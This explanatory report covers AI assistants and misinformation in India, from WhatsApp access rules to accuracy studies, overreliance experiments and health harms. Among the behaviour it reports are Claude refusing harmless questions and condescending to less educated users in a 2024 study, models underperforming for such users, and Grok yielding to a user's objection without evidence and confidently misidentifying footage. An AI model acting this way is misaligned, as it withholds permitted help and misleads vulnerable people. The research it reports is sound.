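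People also show forwards to an assistant and ask whether they are real. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a case that the British fact-checkers Full Fact investigated in November 2025. The chatbot Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens, Google's image search tool, had both presented fake images as scenes from a real attack on a train at Huntingdon. Someone who gets such an answer is worse off than someone who never checked, because a second source now supports the false picture.

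### Who controls access to WhatsApp's users

Meta AI is the only assistant available through WhatsApp's AI button and search bar, and it appears in a user's list of conversations once they have used it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* Users can't switch it off, and Meta may use their conversations with it to target advertisements, according to Storyboard18's *Meta bans third-party AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Perplexity from WhatsApp*.

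Rival assistants used to reach people through the WhatsApp Business Platform, which airlines and banks also use to answer customers. Ribera (2026) says in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia were all available there until January 2026. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude companies that offer general-purpose AI assistants, with effect from 15 January. Ordinary businesses could still run chatbots for their own customers.

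Italy's competition authority was the first to order interim measures against Meta's ban on rivals, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* describes. Meta then readmitted rivals in Europe for a fee, which it temporarily dropped in May 2026. On 9 June, the European Commission announced an order for Meta to restore its terms from before October 2025, including free access, within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It had provisionally concluded that Meta was abusing a dominant position and that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban.

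The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had also cited technical pressure on its systems, but the Commission rejected that argument too, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

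Meta readmits rival AI providers to the WhatsApp Business Platform only where the law requires it. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, lists only a few such places.

| Users in | Rival general assistants allowed | Fee per message |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | since 16 February 2026 | none since 13 May |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | since 11 March 2026 | none since 13 May |
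| Brazil | since 11 March 2026 | yes |
| Türkiye | since 15 October 2026 | none |
| India and all other countries | no | – |

Türkiye joined after its competition authority opened an investigation and imposed interim measures in June (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*).

A similar case in India would need a finding that WhatsApp is dominant, and an appeal tribunal has already upheld one for smartphone messaging, according to King Stubb & Kasiva's *Appellate Tribunal Affirms Core Competition Concerns in WhatsApp-Meta Privacy Policy Case*. Meta and WhatsApp then told the Supreme Court of India (2026) that they would carry out the tribunal's directions by 16 March. That dispute was about users' data, so anyone who challenged the ban on assistants would still have to show that it abuses WhatsApp's dominance.

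Indians can still use ChatGPT or Gemini through their own apps, as the user numbers show. The ban matters most to people who rarely leave WhatsApp, since Meta AI is the only general assistant they will find there. These people therefore all depend on the same model. If two equally popular assistants each gave systematically false answers to 5 per cent of questions, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.25 per cent of questions. On another 9.5 per cent, only one would be wrong, so half the users would be misled. The average number of misled people would be the same as with a single assistant, but anyone who compared the two could notice when they disagreed. This benefit is smaller with real models, which learn from much of the same text and share some errors.

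Since October 2026 Meta has charged businesses for each reply they send to customers on WhatsApp. This puts pressure on smaller services because it raises the cost of bots that run on other companies' models, as Outlook Business' *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year* (2026) predicted. Fact-checkers and health organisations that answer questions on WhatsApp may have to pay too.

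The ban also restricts research. Eltigani and colleagues point out that they ran WaLLM before the ban, and Meta's terms would now prevent a university from offering Indians a similar general assistant on WhatsApp. Meta has records of what Indians ask an assistant there but has not published them.

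## How accurate assistants are in Indian languages and on breaking news

How many people an assistant misleads depends on how often it gets their questions wrong. Its error rate is higher in some languages than in others, and higher for a video that appeared an hour ago than for a well-established fact. In 2024 the rate also depended on what the model had read about the user. First-time internet users in India often ask in a language other than English about something they have just received on their phone, so a model's average score in English is a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers they get.

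### The same questions in 20 languages

Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025), in *Better To Ask in English?*, put the same 200 questions to several language models in English and 19 Indian languages. The questions, written in English and then translated, were mostly about the history, geography, politics, literature and economics of India's regions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B model compared each answer with the correct one and scored its factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for eight of the 20 languages.

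| Language | GPT-4o | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.24 | 3.69 | 3.35 | 3.11 |
| Hindi | 4.32 | 3.45 | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| Marathi | 4.11 | 3.42 | 3.03 | 2.65 |
| Telugu | – | 3.54 | 2.86 | 1.93 |
| Tamil | – | 3.43 | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| Bengali | – | 2.69 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| Sindhi | – | 2.12 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| Manipuri | – | 1.66 | 2.52 | 1.02 |

The three small models (Gemma is Google's, Llama is Meta's) did worse in every Indian language than in English. Rohera and colleagues conclude that models consistently do better in English, but in their own results GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored slightly higher in Hindi. That 0.08-point difference could easily be chance with 200 questions, so GPT-4o was probably about as accurate in Hindi as in English and perhaps a little worse in Marathi. The researchers could not afford to run it in the other 17 languages,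 where the small models did worst.

GPT-4o made factual errors in Marathi on questions it answered correctly in English. Asked in English who established the Bahmani Sultanate, a medieval kingdom in southern India, it named the founder and gave the correct year, 1347. In Marathi it named the same man but gave the year as 1431. Asked in English who edited *Darpan*, the first Marathi newspaper, it named the right man. In Marathi it named someone else and dated the paper to 1941, more than a century too late.

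The seven Indian languages that Rohera and colleagues place in the best group (Hindi, Marathi, Maithili, Nepali, Dogri, Sanskrit and Konkani) all normally use Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A small model that has learned some Hindi can probably make sense of a question in Dogri because the letters and many of the words are the same, but it gets no such help with Bengali or Tamil. The number of speakers doesn't explain the ranking. All three small models scored lower in Bengali, which has roughly a hundred million speakers in India and plenty of text online, than in Dogri, which has a few million speakers.

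The study used one of the tested models as the judge, and no person checked its scores. If the judge reads Manipuri badly, it may have marked correct answers as wrong. The columns for Odia and Urdu are identical in all 18 figures, almost certainly because of a copying error, so at least one of the two languages has no usable result. All the models date from 2024, but the gap between English and Hindi had already closed in the strongest one, so today's leading models probably answer common factual questions about equally well in both. That inference is much weaker for Sindhi or Manipuri.

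None of the 200 questions was about health, the largest subject among WaLLM's users. Translated questions about sultans and newspapers don't test whether a model understands the local names for plants and symptoms that people may use when asking about remedies. The questions were also neatly written, whereas people who read with difficulty will speak theirs, often in dialect and with background noise such as a television.

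Spoken questions add a step at which an assistant can go wrong, because it has to transcribe them first. As an invented example, suppose it transcribes 90 per cent of spoken questions adequately and answers 95 per cent of those correctly. It then gets about 86 per cent of spoken questions right (0.90 × 0.95), and mishearing causes about two thirds of the failures. A good score on typed Hindi therefore doesn't carry over to spoken Hindi. People who can read can notice a mistake in the on-screen transcript, but those who can't may not realise that the fluent answer they hear is to a different question.

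### What the model had read about the user

Two people can ask the same question in the same language and get answers of different quality. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3-8B. The test used 817 questions built around common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, all multiple-choice and in English. Each question came after a short biography of the supposed user, whose education, command of English or country of origin varied. Each model also answered the questions without a biography, for comparison.

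All three models got significantly fewer of the misconception questions right when the biography described a less educated person or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, the drop was clear only for Claude, and GPT-4's was too small to distinguish from chance. The largest drops came when the person was both less educated and a non-native speaker, which describes a large share of India's new internet users. Country mattered less. When the biographies described highly educated people from the United States, Iran and China, the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama was about the same across the three countries, while Claude did worse for the Iranians. When they described less educated people from the same countries, accuracy fell for most combinations of model and test.

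Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted as failures to give the right answer. It declined almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6 per cent of questions without a biography. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it answered the same kinds of question correctly for other users. It also refused to discuss some subjects, including female health, with less educated users from Iran or Russia. For a woman who has nobody else to ask, a refusal could do as much harm as a wrong answer.

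Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect the training method is the cause. Companies have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and raters who worry about misleading a novice may reward the model for not answering. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

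Few people give a biography before asking a question, and a language model wrote most of the biographies in the experiment, so they leaned towards caricature. The three models tested are also long out of date, and training has changed a great deal since. The result is best treated as a record of a failure in 2024 and a reason to repeat the test on each new model. Refusals of harmless questions have become rare. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on very easy questions without any description of the user, and only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6 per cent of attempts and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in 0.6 per cent.

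Assistants can now also learn about users by remembering earlier conversations, and spelling and word choice reveal a lot about a user's schooling. On a phone that a family shares, the stored details may describe the son while his mother is typing. A model that adjusts its answers to the user would then give her answers meant for him.

### An airport in Sudan

Breaking news poses a different problem, because nobody has yet written down the correct answer. On 7 May 2025 India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan in what it called Operation Sindoor, after gunmen had killed 26 tourists in Kashmir. The fighting lasted four days. In the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025), Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, said he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of the first day. Several television channels falsely announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan. Many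 people on X asked Grok, the chatbot built into the site, whether what they were seeing was real.

On 11 May an Indian air marshal listed Nur Khan, near Islamabad, among the airbases India had hit. A video of wrecked aircraft soon spread on X as footage of the damage there, and Grok identified it as a missile strike on the base, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025). India had hit the base, but the video came from Khartoum, Sudan. Alt News noticed that all the planes were passenger aircraft and that one had "Sudan" on its tail. A reverse image search then found a copy on Instagram from 31 March, more than a month before the fighting. A specialist in open-source investigation compared the video with satellite images for BOOM (2025) and confirmed that it showed Khartoum's international airport.

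In another error from the same week, Grok still misidentified a video after a user objected. *When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) describes a video that Kangana Ranaut, an actor and BJP member of parliament, shared as footage of the operation. Asked about it, Grok said it showed airstrikes on the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur and cited the sandy desert terrain as evidence. A user evidently pointed out that India had attacked from the air, whereas the clip showed firing from the ground. Grok agreed at once but replied that the video "likely shows aerial strike aftermath". The clip came from a 2015 machine-gun event for hobbyists in Kentucky.

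The user's objection was sound, but it didn't improve the answer. Grok changed its description of the scene to fit what the user had said, but still assumed the scene was in Pakistan. Only somebody who looked for the original recording could find out that it wasn't. When an assistant gives way in an argument, it may be responding to the objection rather than to any new evidence.

Grok also relied on the reports it was supposed to check. It treated a video of a supposed Indian naval attack on Karachi's port as real and cited Indian media coverage. The footage showed a plane crash in Philadelphia, and the attack on Karachi that Indian channels were reporting had not happened. WhatsApp users who checked forwards against the television news had been misled in the same way. An assistant that searches the web during a crisis can be misled more quickly and cite more sources.

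Chowdhury (2025), in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*, found that many of Grok's checks were accurate. Nobody counted all its answers, so these cases don't give an error rate. But some of the errors could have got people hurt. When shown a photograph of the journalist Rana Ayyub, Grok identified her as a YouTuber whom police had arrested on accusations of spying for Pakistan. The rumour about the black SUV in Assam also singled out particular people.

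### Before and after the fact-check

Grok was still making such mistakes the following year. After an attack on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, users asked it where a video of the damage came from. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, Chandra (2026) collected the replies. Within about a day, Grok had very confidently said that the video showed a 2014 attack in Pakistan, a 2021 attack in Afghanistan and the attack in Minab. When one user asked for proof that it was from Pakistan, Grok linked to an old news report whose footage didn't match. An investigative reporter had located the building in Minab by its coordinates.

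In May 2025 Grok had mostly accepted false footage as real, but in this case it called real footage an old hoax. That error makes it just as hard for people to tell real footage from fake. Grok's replies were inconsistent, so users who compared them had a reason to doubt them.

Full Fact ran a more systematic test. From February 2026, its reporters took claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini. They asked again after publishing the fact-check. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. The published list has 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the fact-check came out and six errors from afterwards.

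| Model | Claims it got wrong before publication, of the 33 |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

These counts come from Full Fact's list, which leaves out claims that every model got right. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the counts can't be turned into error rates or compared with the May 2025 results. The newest Gemini model in the test made fewer errors than the older two, and Grok made by far the most.

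Of the 33 claims, 27 concerned a picture or a video. Several models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window as real, and others identified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as footage from Belfast. Two of the misread videos came from South Asian communities in Britain. Grok and one Gemini model mistook a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for an election victory party, and Grok mistook a Gujarati community event for a council meeting.

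Many of the answers improved after Full Fact published its article, which the models often cited. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window or the Bengali video got it right afterwards. But two Gemini models still presented a fake photograph of the Earth from space as genuine, and Grok withdrew a false statement about the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

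OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used the channel for software developers, which OpenAI said differs from what ordinary ChatGPT users see. OpenAI also said the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. The objection about links is fair, since an Indian user would normally send the picture. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors, when fact-checks of the claims were already online. It is weak evidence of what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

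The first day matters most for forwarded messages, so an assistant that gets a claim right only after a fact-checker has published will, like the tiplines, be too late for most images. It could do much better with rumours that come back. For example, if it recognised the shortened kidnapping video, it could point people to BOOM's old article in any language.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

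An assistant that can't identify a video does less harm if it admits this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do so on factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health and law, and found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, what the firm calls the hallucination rate is

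guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or held back. In November 2026, wrong answers made up 59 per cent of these failures for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share was only 4 per cent at some settings.

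A high guessing rate doesn't mean that most answers are wrong, because the rate ignores every question that the model got right. The share of all questions that end in a wrong answer is

wrong answers = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. The firm also gives it a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly. Its guessing rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, is therefore roughly 57 per cent (12 ÷ 21). A model with a guessing rate of 4 per cent that could answer only half the questions correctly would be wrong 2 per cent of the time, but would leave the user without a full answer far more often. The questions are hard, so people asking about everyday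 matters should see fewer errors.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't comparable with the GPT-6 Astra figure, because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy in the meantime.

Companies can choose how much their models guess. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a refusal, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In general, if a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when

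probability of being right > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*).

For a pub quiz, *L* might be 1. For the dose of a child's fever medicine, it might be 9, and the model should then answer only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. A doctor using the same assistant can catch a bad guess, so the threshold could be lower for her than for a mother who has nobody to check with. A single threshold for everyone will suit one of them badly. The next section covers whether people notice wrong answers at all.

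### Questions about pictures

Most of the errors in Full Fact's list concerned images, and so do many forwarded messages. Assistants make mistakes about images even on questions that almost anyone can answer. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong in early tests, and grouped them in sets of four near-identical questions. Each of the 18 models tried every question six times.

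The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right. People who tried one question from each set got 91 per cent right, so the best models were at least as accurate as a person working carefully with pen and paper. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Since 58 per cent of the questions included a picture, those questions produced at least about twice as many wrong answers per question as the rest.

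Using high rather than low reasoning effort improved Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on arithmetic and similar tasks, but by only 3 on pictures. These scores come from a measure that requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a set. A model that got three of the questions right every time and the fourth wrong once in six attempts would have only a one-in-three chance of passing.

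About half of the shortfall on this measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. Systematic and random errors, as in the dengue example, are therefore both common. Different assistants can also share an error. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question while mostly getting the other three right.

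*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested 24 models on 522 visual puzzles, is a closer test than counting mugs of whether a model can tell Khartoum from Rawalpindi. Of 8,573 failed first attempts, 21 per cent came from missing a decisive clue in the picture and 20 per cent from misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. A viewer who overlooks the word "Sudan" on an aircraft's tail makes the first kind of mistake. But a model can read every detail correctly and still not know that a genuine photograph of dead children is five years old and from Syria, because establishing that requires finding the earlier copy.

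The gap between models was much wider for pictures than for text. On picture questions, under the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62. Among the small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 26 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 4. Small models are cheap to run, which makes them attractive for a free service with hundreds of millions of users, but Full Fact couldn't tell which version people get in the apps. All 18 models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison left out Meta AI, the only general assistant inside WhatsApp in India.

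## How far users rely on an assistant's wrong answers

A wrong answer does most of its harm when the user believes it and acts on it, which researchers call overreliance. Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct answer, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats it as potentially just as harmful. The best evidence from India comes from an experiment in which community health workers accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers. These women were trained and were judging questions from their own field, so people without training might do worse.

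### One chatbot in four voices

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) describes an experiment in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. The 61 participants were ASHAs, aged 41 on average and with about 15 years in the job. None had ever used a chatbot built on a language model. A researcher met each woman alone, read the instructions aloud in Hindi and showed her pictures of WhatsApp conversations with a health chatbot. The conversations were fixed because a live model would have worded its answers differently each time.

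The chatbot had four versions, which gave the same advice in different voices. Their answers to a question about when a baby should get the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, show the difference:

- The neutral version answered that the vaccine is due at birth, or up to the age of one if the baby missed it.
- The majority version put it as what 84 per cent of ASHAs in the local area did.
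- The friendly version attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA working nearby.
- The official version cited Health Department guidelines and had the department's emblem as its profile picture.

The researchers had made up the 84 per cent and Radhika, and told the participants so at the end.

Each ASHA judged four answers and said whether she would follow the advice. Two questions were easy because a clear rule applied. The other two were ambiguous because official guidance clashed with village life. In one, a mother wants to give birth in hospital but her family objects. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. About half of all the answers were wrong.

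Wadhwa and colleagues measured how well the women told good advice from bad with

calibrated trust = share of correct answers followed − share of wrong answers followed.

Calibrated trust, like discernment for headlines, is the percentage of correct answers a person follows minus the percentage of wrong answers they follow. Someone who follows every answer or none scores 0, and someone who follows all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones scores 100. On the easy questions, the ASHAs followed 84.7 per cent of the correct answers and 58.7 per cent of the wrong ones, so their calibrated trust was 26.0 points. On the ambiguous questions, they followed 85.5 per cent and 61.7 per cent, so it was 23.8 points.

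| Version | Easy: correct followed | Easy: wrong followed | Easy: calibrated trust | Ambiguous: correct followed | Ambiguous: wrong followed | Ambiguous: calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Majority | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Friendly | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
| Official | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

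The percentages are based on very few answers. They imply that, on easy questions, the ASHAs followed 18 of 20 wrong answers from the friendly version and 1 of 11 from the official version. With so few answers, the friendly version's negative scores are probably due to chance, and it is safer to say that the women could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between the two versions is far too large to be due to chance. Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that ambiguous questions made the women worse at judging answers, but the overall score fell by only two points. They print identical regression results for the easy and ambiguous questions, apparently by mistake, so the simple percentages are more reliable.

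The ASHAs also compared the versions in pairs. They liked the friendly version best, choosing it in 53 of its 61 comparisons, even though it had misled them most. They chose the official version in 11. A company that selected a voice by user preference would pick the friendly one.

### Why the official voice protected them

Wadhwa and colleagues think the friendly voice reassured the women as a colleague's agreement would. One ASHA said of an easy question, "I didn't stop to think. It was just a quick yes." Another accepted the false advice that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this rule, but the chatbot said that an ASHA from her own health centre gave the same advice, and she thought it might be an update she had missed. Many people also judge a WhatsApp forward by who sent it. The stiff official style, by contrast,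 made the women slow down and compare the advice with what they knew.

A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a wrong answer in the official voice misstated rules the women had learned in training, while a wrong answer in the friendly voice reported what another ASHA had done. The women could not check such a report, and it was quite plausible, since some ASHAs surely do give up when a family refuses. On either explanation, the official voice helped because the women already knew the guidelines.

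The main reason to be careful about applying these results to first-time internet users is that they may not know enough to check an answer. A mother who has never seen the vaccination schedule has nothing to compare an answer with, and she might follow it because it sounds official. Villagers in Uttar Pradesh were readiest to share posts that seemed to come from journalists, which points in that direction. The results for the friendly version may not carry over either, because it drew on ties between colleagues that most people don't have with a stranger called Radhika.

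The neutral version is the closest to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The ASHAs followed 18 of its 33 wrong answers, or 55 per cent, though with so few answers the true figure could be anywhere from about 38 to 72 per cent. People with less schooling and no health training would probably follow more. More experienced and better educated ASHAs tended to accept fewer wrong answers, but the differences were not statistically significant. The ASHAs were a good stand-in for first-time internet users in one respect, because they too were new to chatbots. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research that found ASHAs knew little about AI and often treated its output as infallible.

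The setting was also artificial, because the women judged a picture with a researcher beside them and had nothing to lose by saying yes. Politeness may have raised the share of answers they followed, both right and wrong, but it can't explain the differences between the voices. A real assistant is wrong much less than half the time on simple questions, and people who rarely see errors may check less.

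Suppose an assistant answers 100 easy questions and gets five wrong. Users who behaved like the ASHAs would follow about three of the five wrong answers and reject about 14 of the 95 correct ones. Underreliance would be far more common than overreliance, but Wadhwa and colleagues consider it less serious, because an ASHA who rejects good advice falls back on her training, supervisor and colleagues. A first-time user who rejects good advice may rely on a forwarded message instead.

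### Who trusts assistants

People who know little about how assistants work seem to trust them more. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students in Edinburgh. Those who said they understood language models rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among those who did not or weren't sure. That difference only just reached statistical significance. The gap was wider between students who used ChatGPT more than once a week (3.43) and the rest (2.85). One student in an interview had become more cautious after looking up ChatGPT's references and finding that they did not exist, but people who can't check references would not learn caution this way.

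*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025, also found that weekly use predicted trust far better than age, gender, education or politics did. About 67 per cent of respondents trusted assistants at least somewhat on health. Respondents trusted doctors, online search and friends more, and newspapers, television and social media less. Using an assistant may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more, and the survey doesn't show which. The respondents were also far from new to the internet, as 89 per cent rated their digital skills good or very good.

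Users may overestimate how much they know. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school pupils mostly rated chatbots fairly highly, although some had caught them inventing facts, and interviews suggested that the pupils overrated their own understanding of AI. *The Decision to Verify* cites experiments in which people found answers about as accurately with a chatbot as with a web search. Those who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when they were wrong, and some said the answers "sounded reasonable". *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found that people who doubted their own judgement often missed subtle manipulation such as flattery.

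Comparable figures for India are hard to find. Pratahkal's *ऑनलाइन हेल्थ सलाह* (2026) cites the consultancy BCG for the claim that 60 per cent of Indians trust online health tips as much as they trust a doctor. The figure covers all online advice, from influencers' videos to chatbots, so it is weak evidence of trust in assistants.

### Whether warnings help

Most assistants show a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better. They recruited 500 American adults online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual warning. The other 384 people first read a series of cards, each describing a risk, giving an example of a bad answer to a health question and explaining what was wrong with it. The cards covered general risks for some of these groups and health-specific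 risks for others. Half of these groups also learned how language models work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations about health and answered questions about trust.

The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations, close to a medium effect. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference.

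Zhou and colleagues also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use an assistant for health questions, but average confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect differed by AI literacy, which they measured with two factual questions. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. After reading the cards, people who knew more gained confidence, while those who knew less lost much of their trust without becoming more confident. The researchers ran at least ten comparisons of this kind. The split in confidence is still statistically significant after correcting for that many tests, but the split in trust is not.

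Losing some confidence might help the least informed people if they were also the most certain. The experiment can't show whether it did, because participants rated their own confidence and never had to decide whether a particular answer was right. Many wrote in their comments that they should check important information, but they rarely explained what they would check or how.

A general loss of trust can also do harm. Suppose a warning made the ASHAs 10 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, right or wrong. They would follow 74.7 per cent of the correct answers to easy questions and 48.7 per cent of the wrong ones, so their calibrated trust would still be 26 points. If the assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, the warning would make them reject an extra 19 correct answers for each extra wrong one. That could still be worthwhile for drug doses, where one error may do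 great damage, but not for most everyday questions.

Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments where permanent disclaimers or highlighted expressions of uncertainty did reduce overreliance, though the effects varied between tasks and users. They also caution that their results may not hold for people with low digital or health literacy. More than half of their participants had a university degree, and the cards were written in English that the researchers acknowledge may have been too technical for some readers. People who get spoken answers in Bhojpuri would need an entirely different warning, and nobody has tested one with them.

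### What people ask when nobody else is listening

OpenAI estimates that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal. Enock and Margetts found that 31 per cent of weekly users in Britain at least occasionally sought personal or emotional support, such as help with an important decision.

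The most direct evidence from India is a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. For *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*, Khona (2025) asked people on LinkedIn and WhatsApp to paste in their latest messages unedited, and received 238 from 40 people in more than 15 cities. Of the 39 who sent substantial messages, 32 used ChatGPT in several areas of life, mixing work with health, study or personal matters. One described a red throat and a cough. Others asked about relationships and family, and one said nobody should shame people who use it for therapy, because therapy in India is expensive. All the messages were in English or a mixture of Hindi and English, and 34 of the 40 people used ChatGPT every day. Khona points out that the sample lacks villagers, poorer people and those who use other languages.

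Besides its low cost, a chatbot offers privacy. An ASHA in Rajasthan told Wadhwa and colleagues that she could ask the friendly chatbot openly about menstruation or family planning, whereas a doctor would make her feel judged. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Women with less standing than an ASHA probably have even more reason to prefer a private answer.

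### Reported cases of harm in India

Doctors in Hyderabad and Delhi have described at least four patients who were harmed after following a chatbot's advice. In the most serious case, a 30-year-old woman in Hyderabad lost a transplanted kidney and had to go back on dialysis. The Times of India's *Doctors warn against relying on AI tools for medical advice* (2025) quotes Sree Bhushan Raju, a senior kidney specialist at the hospital that had arranged the transplant. He said she had reportedly stopped all her medication after ChatGPT told her she no longer needed it because her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was normal. Stopping anti-rejection drugs is a well-known cause of transplant failure, so the medical part of the story is credible, though the newspaper's reference to antibiotics is probably wrong. The part about ChatGPT rests on what the patient told her doctors.

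The newspaper also describes a 62-year-old diabetic man whose sodium level fell dangerously low after ChatGPT advised him to cut out salt entirely. It doesn't make clear whether any of the doctors it quotes had treated him. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, calls both Hyderabad cases "alleged" in *Incident 1281*.

In Delhi, a 45-year-old man became critically ill after taking drugs meant to prevent HIV infection after exposure. De Sarkar (2026), in *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical*, reports that he bought a 28-day course without a prescription and took it for seven days. He developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a reaction that damages large areas of skin. The broadcaster NDTV gives a similar account, which it attributes to the doctors who treated him, but it names neither them nor the chatbot. The evidence that the drugs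 harmed him is fairly strong, because he was in hospital with a recognised reaction. The chatbot's share of the blame is less clear. A doctor might have prescribed the same drugs, though only after tests and with follow-up, and the pharmacy should have refused to sell him such powerful medicine without a prescription.

The fourth patient suffered internal bleeding after treating back pain with anti-inflammatory painkillers that an AI tool had suggested, according to The Logical Indian's *AIIMS Doctor Warns Against ChatGPT Self-Diagnosis After Patient Suffers Internal Bleeding*. The only source is Uma Kumar, who heads the rheumatology department at a leading public hospital in Delhi. Bleeding is a known risk of these painkillers, and many people take them without asking anyone.

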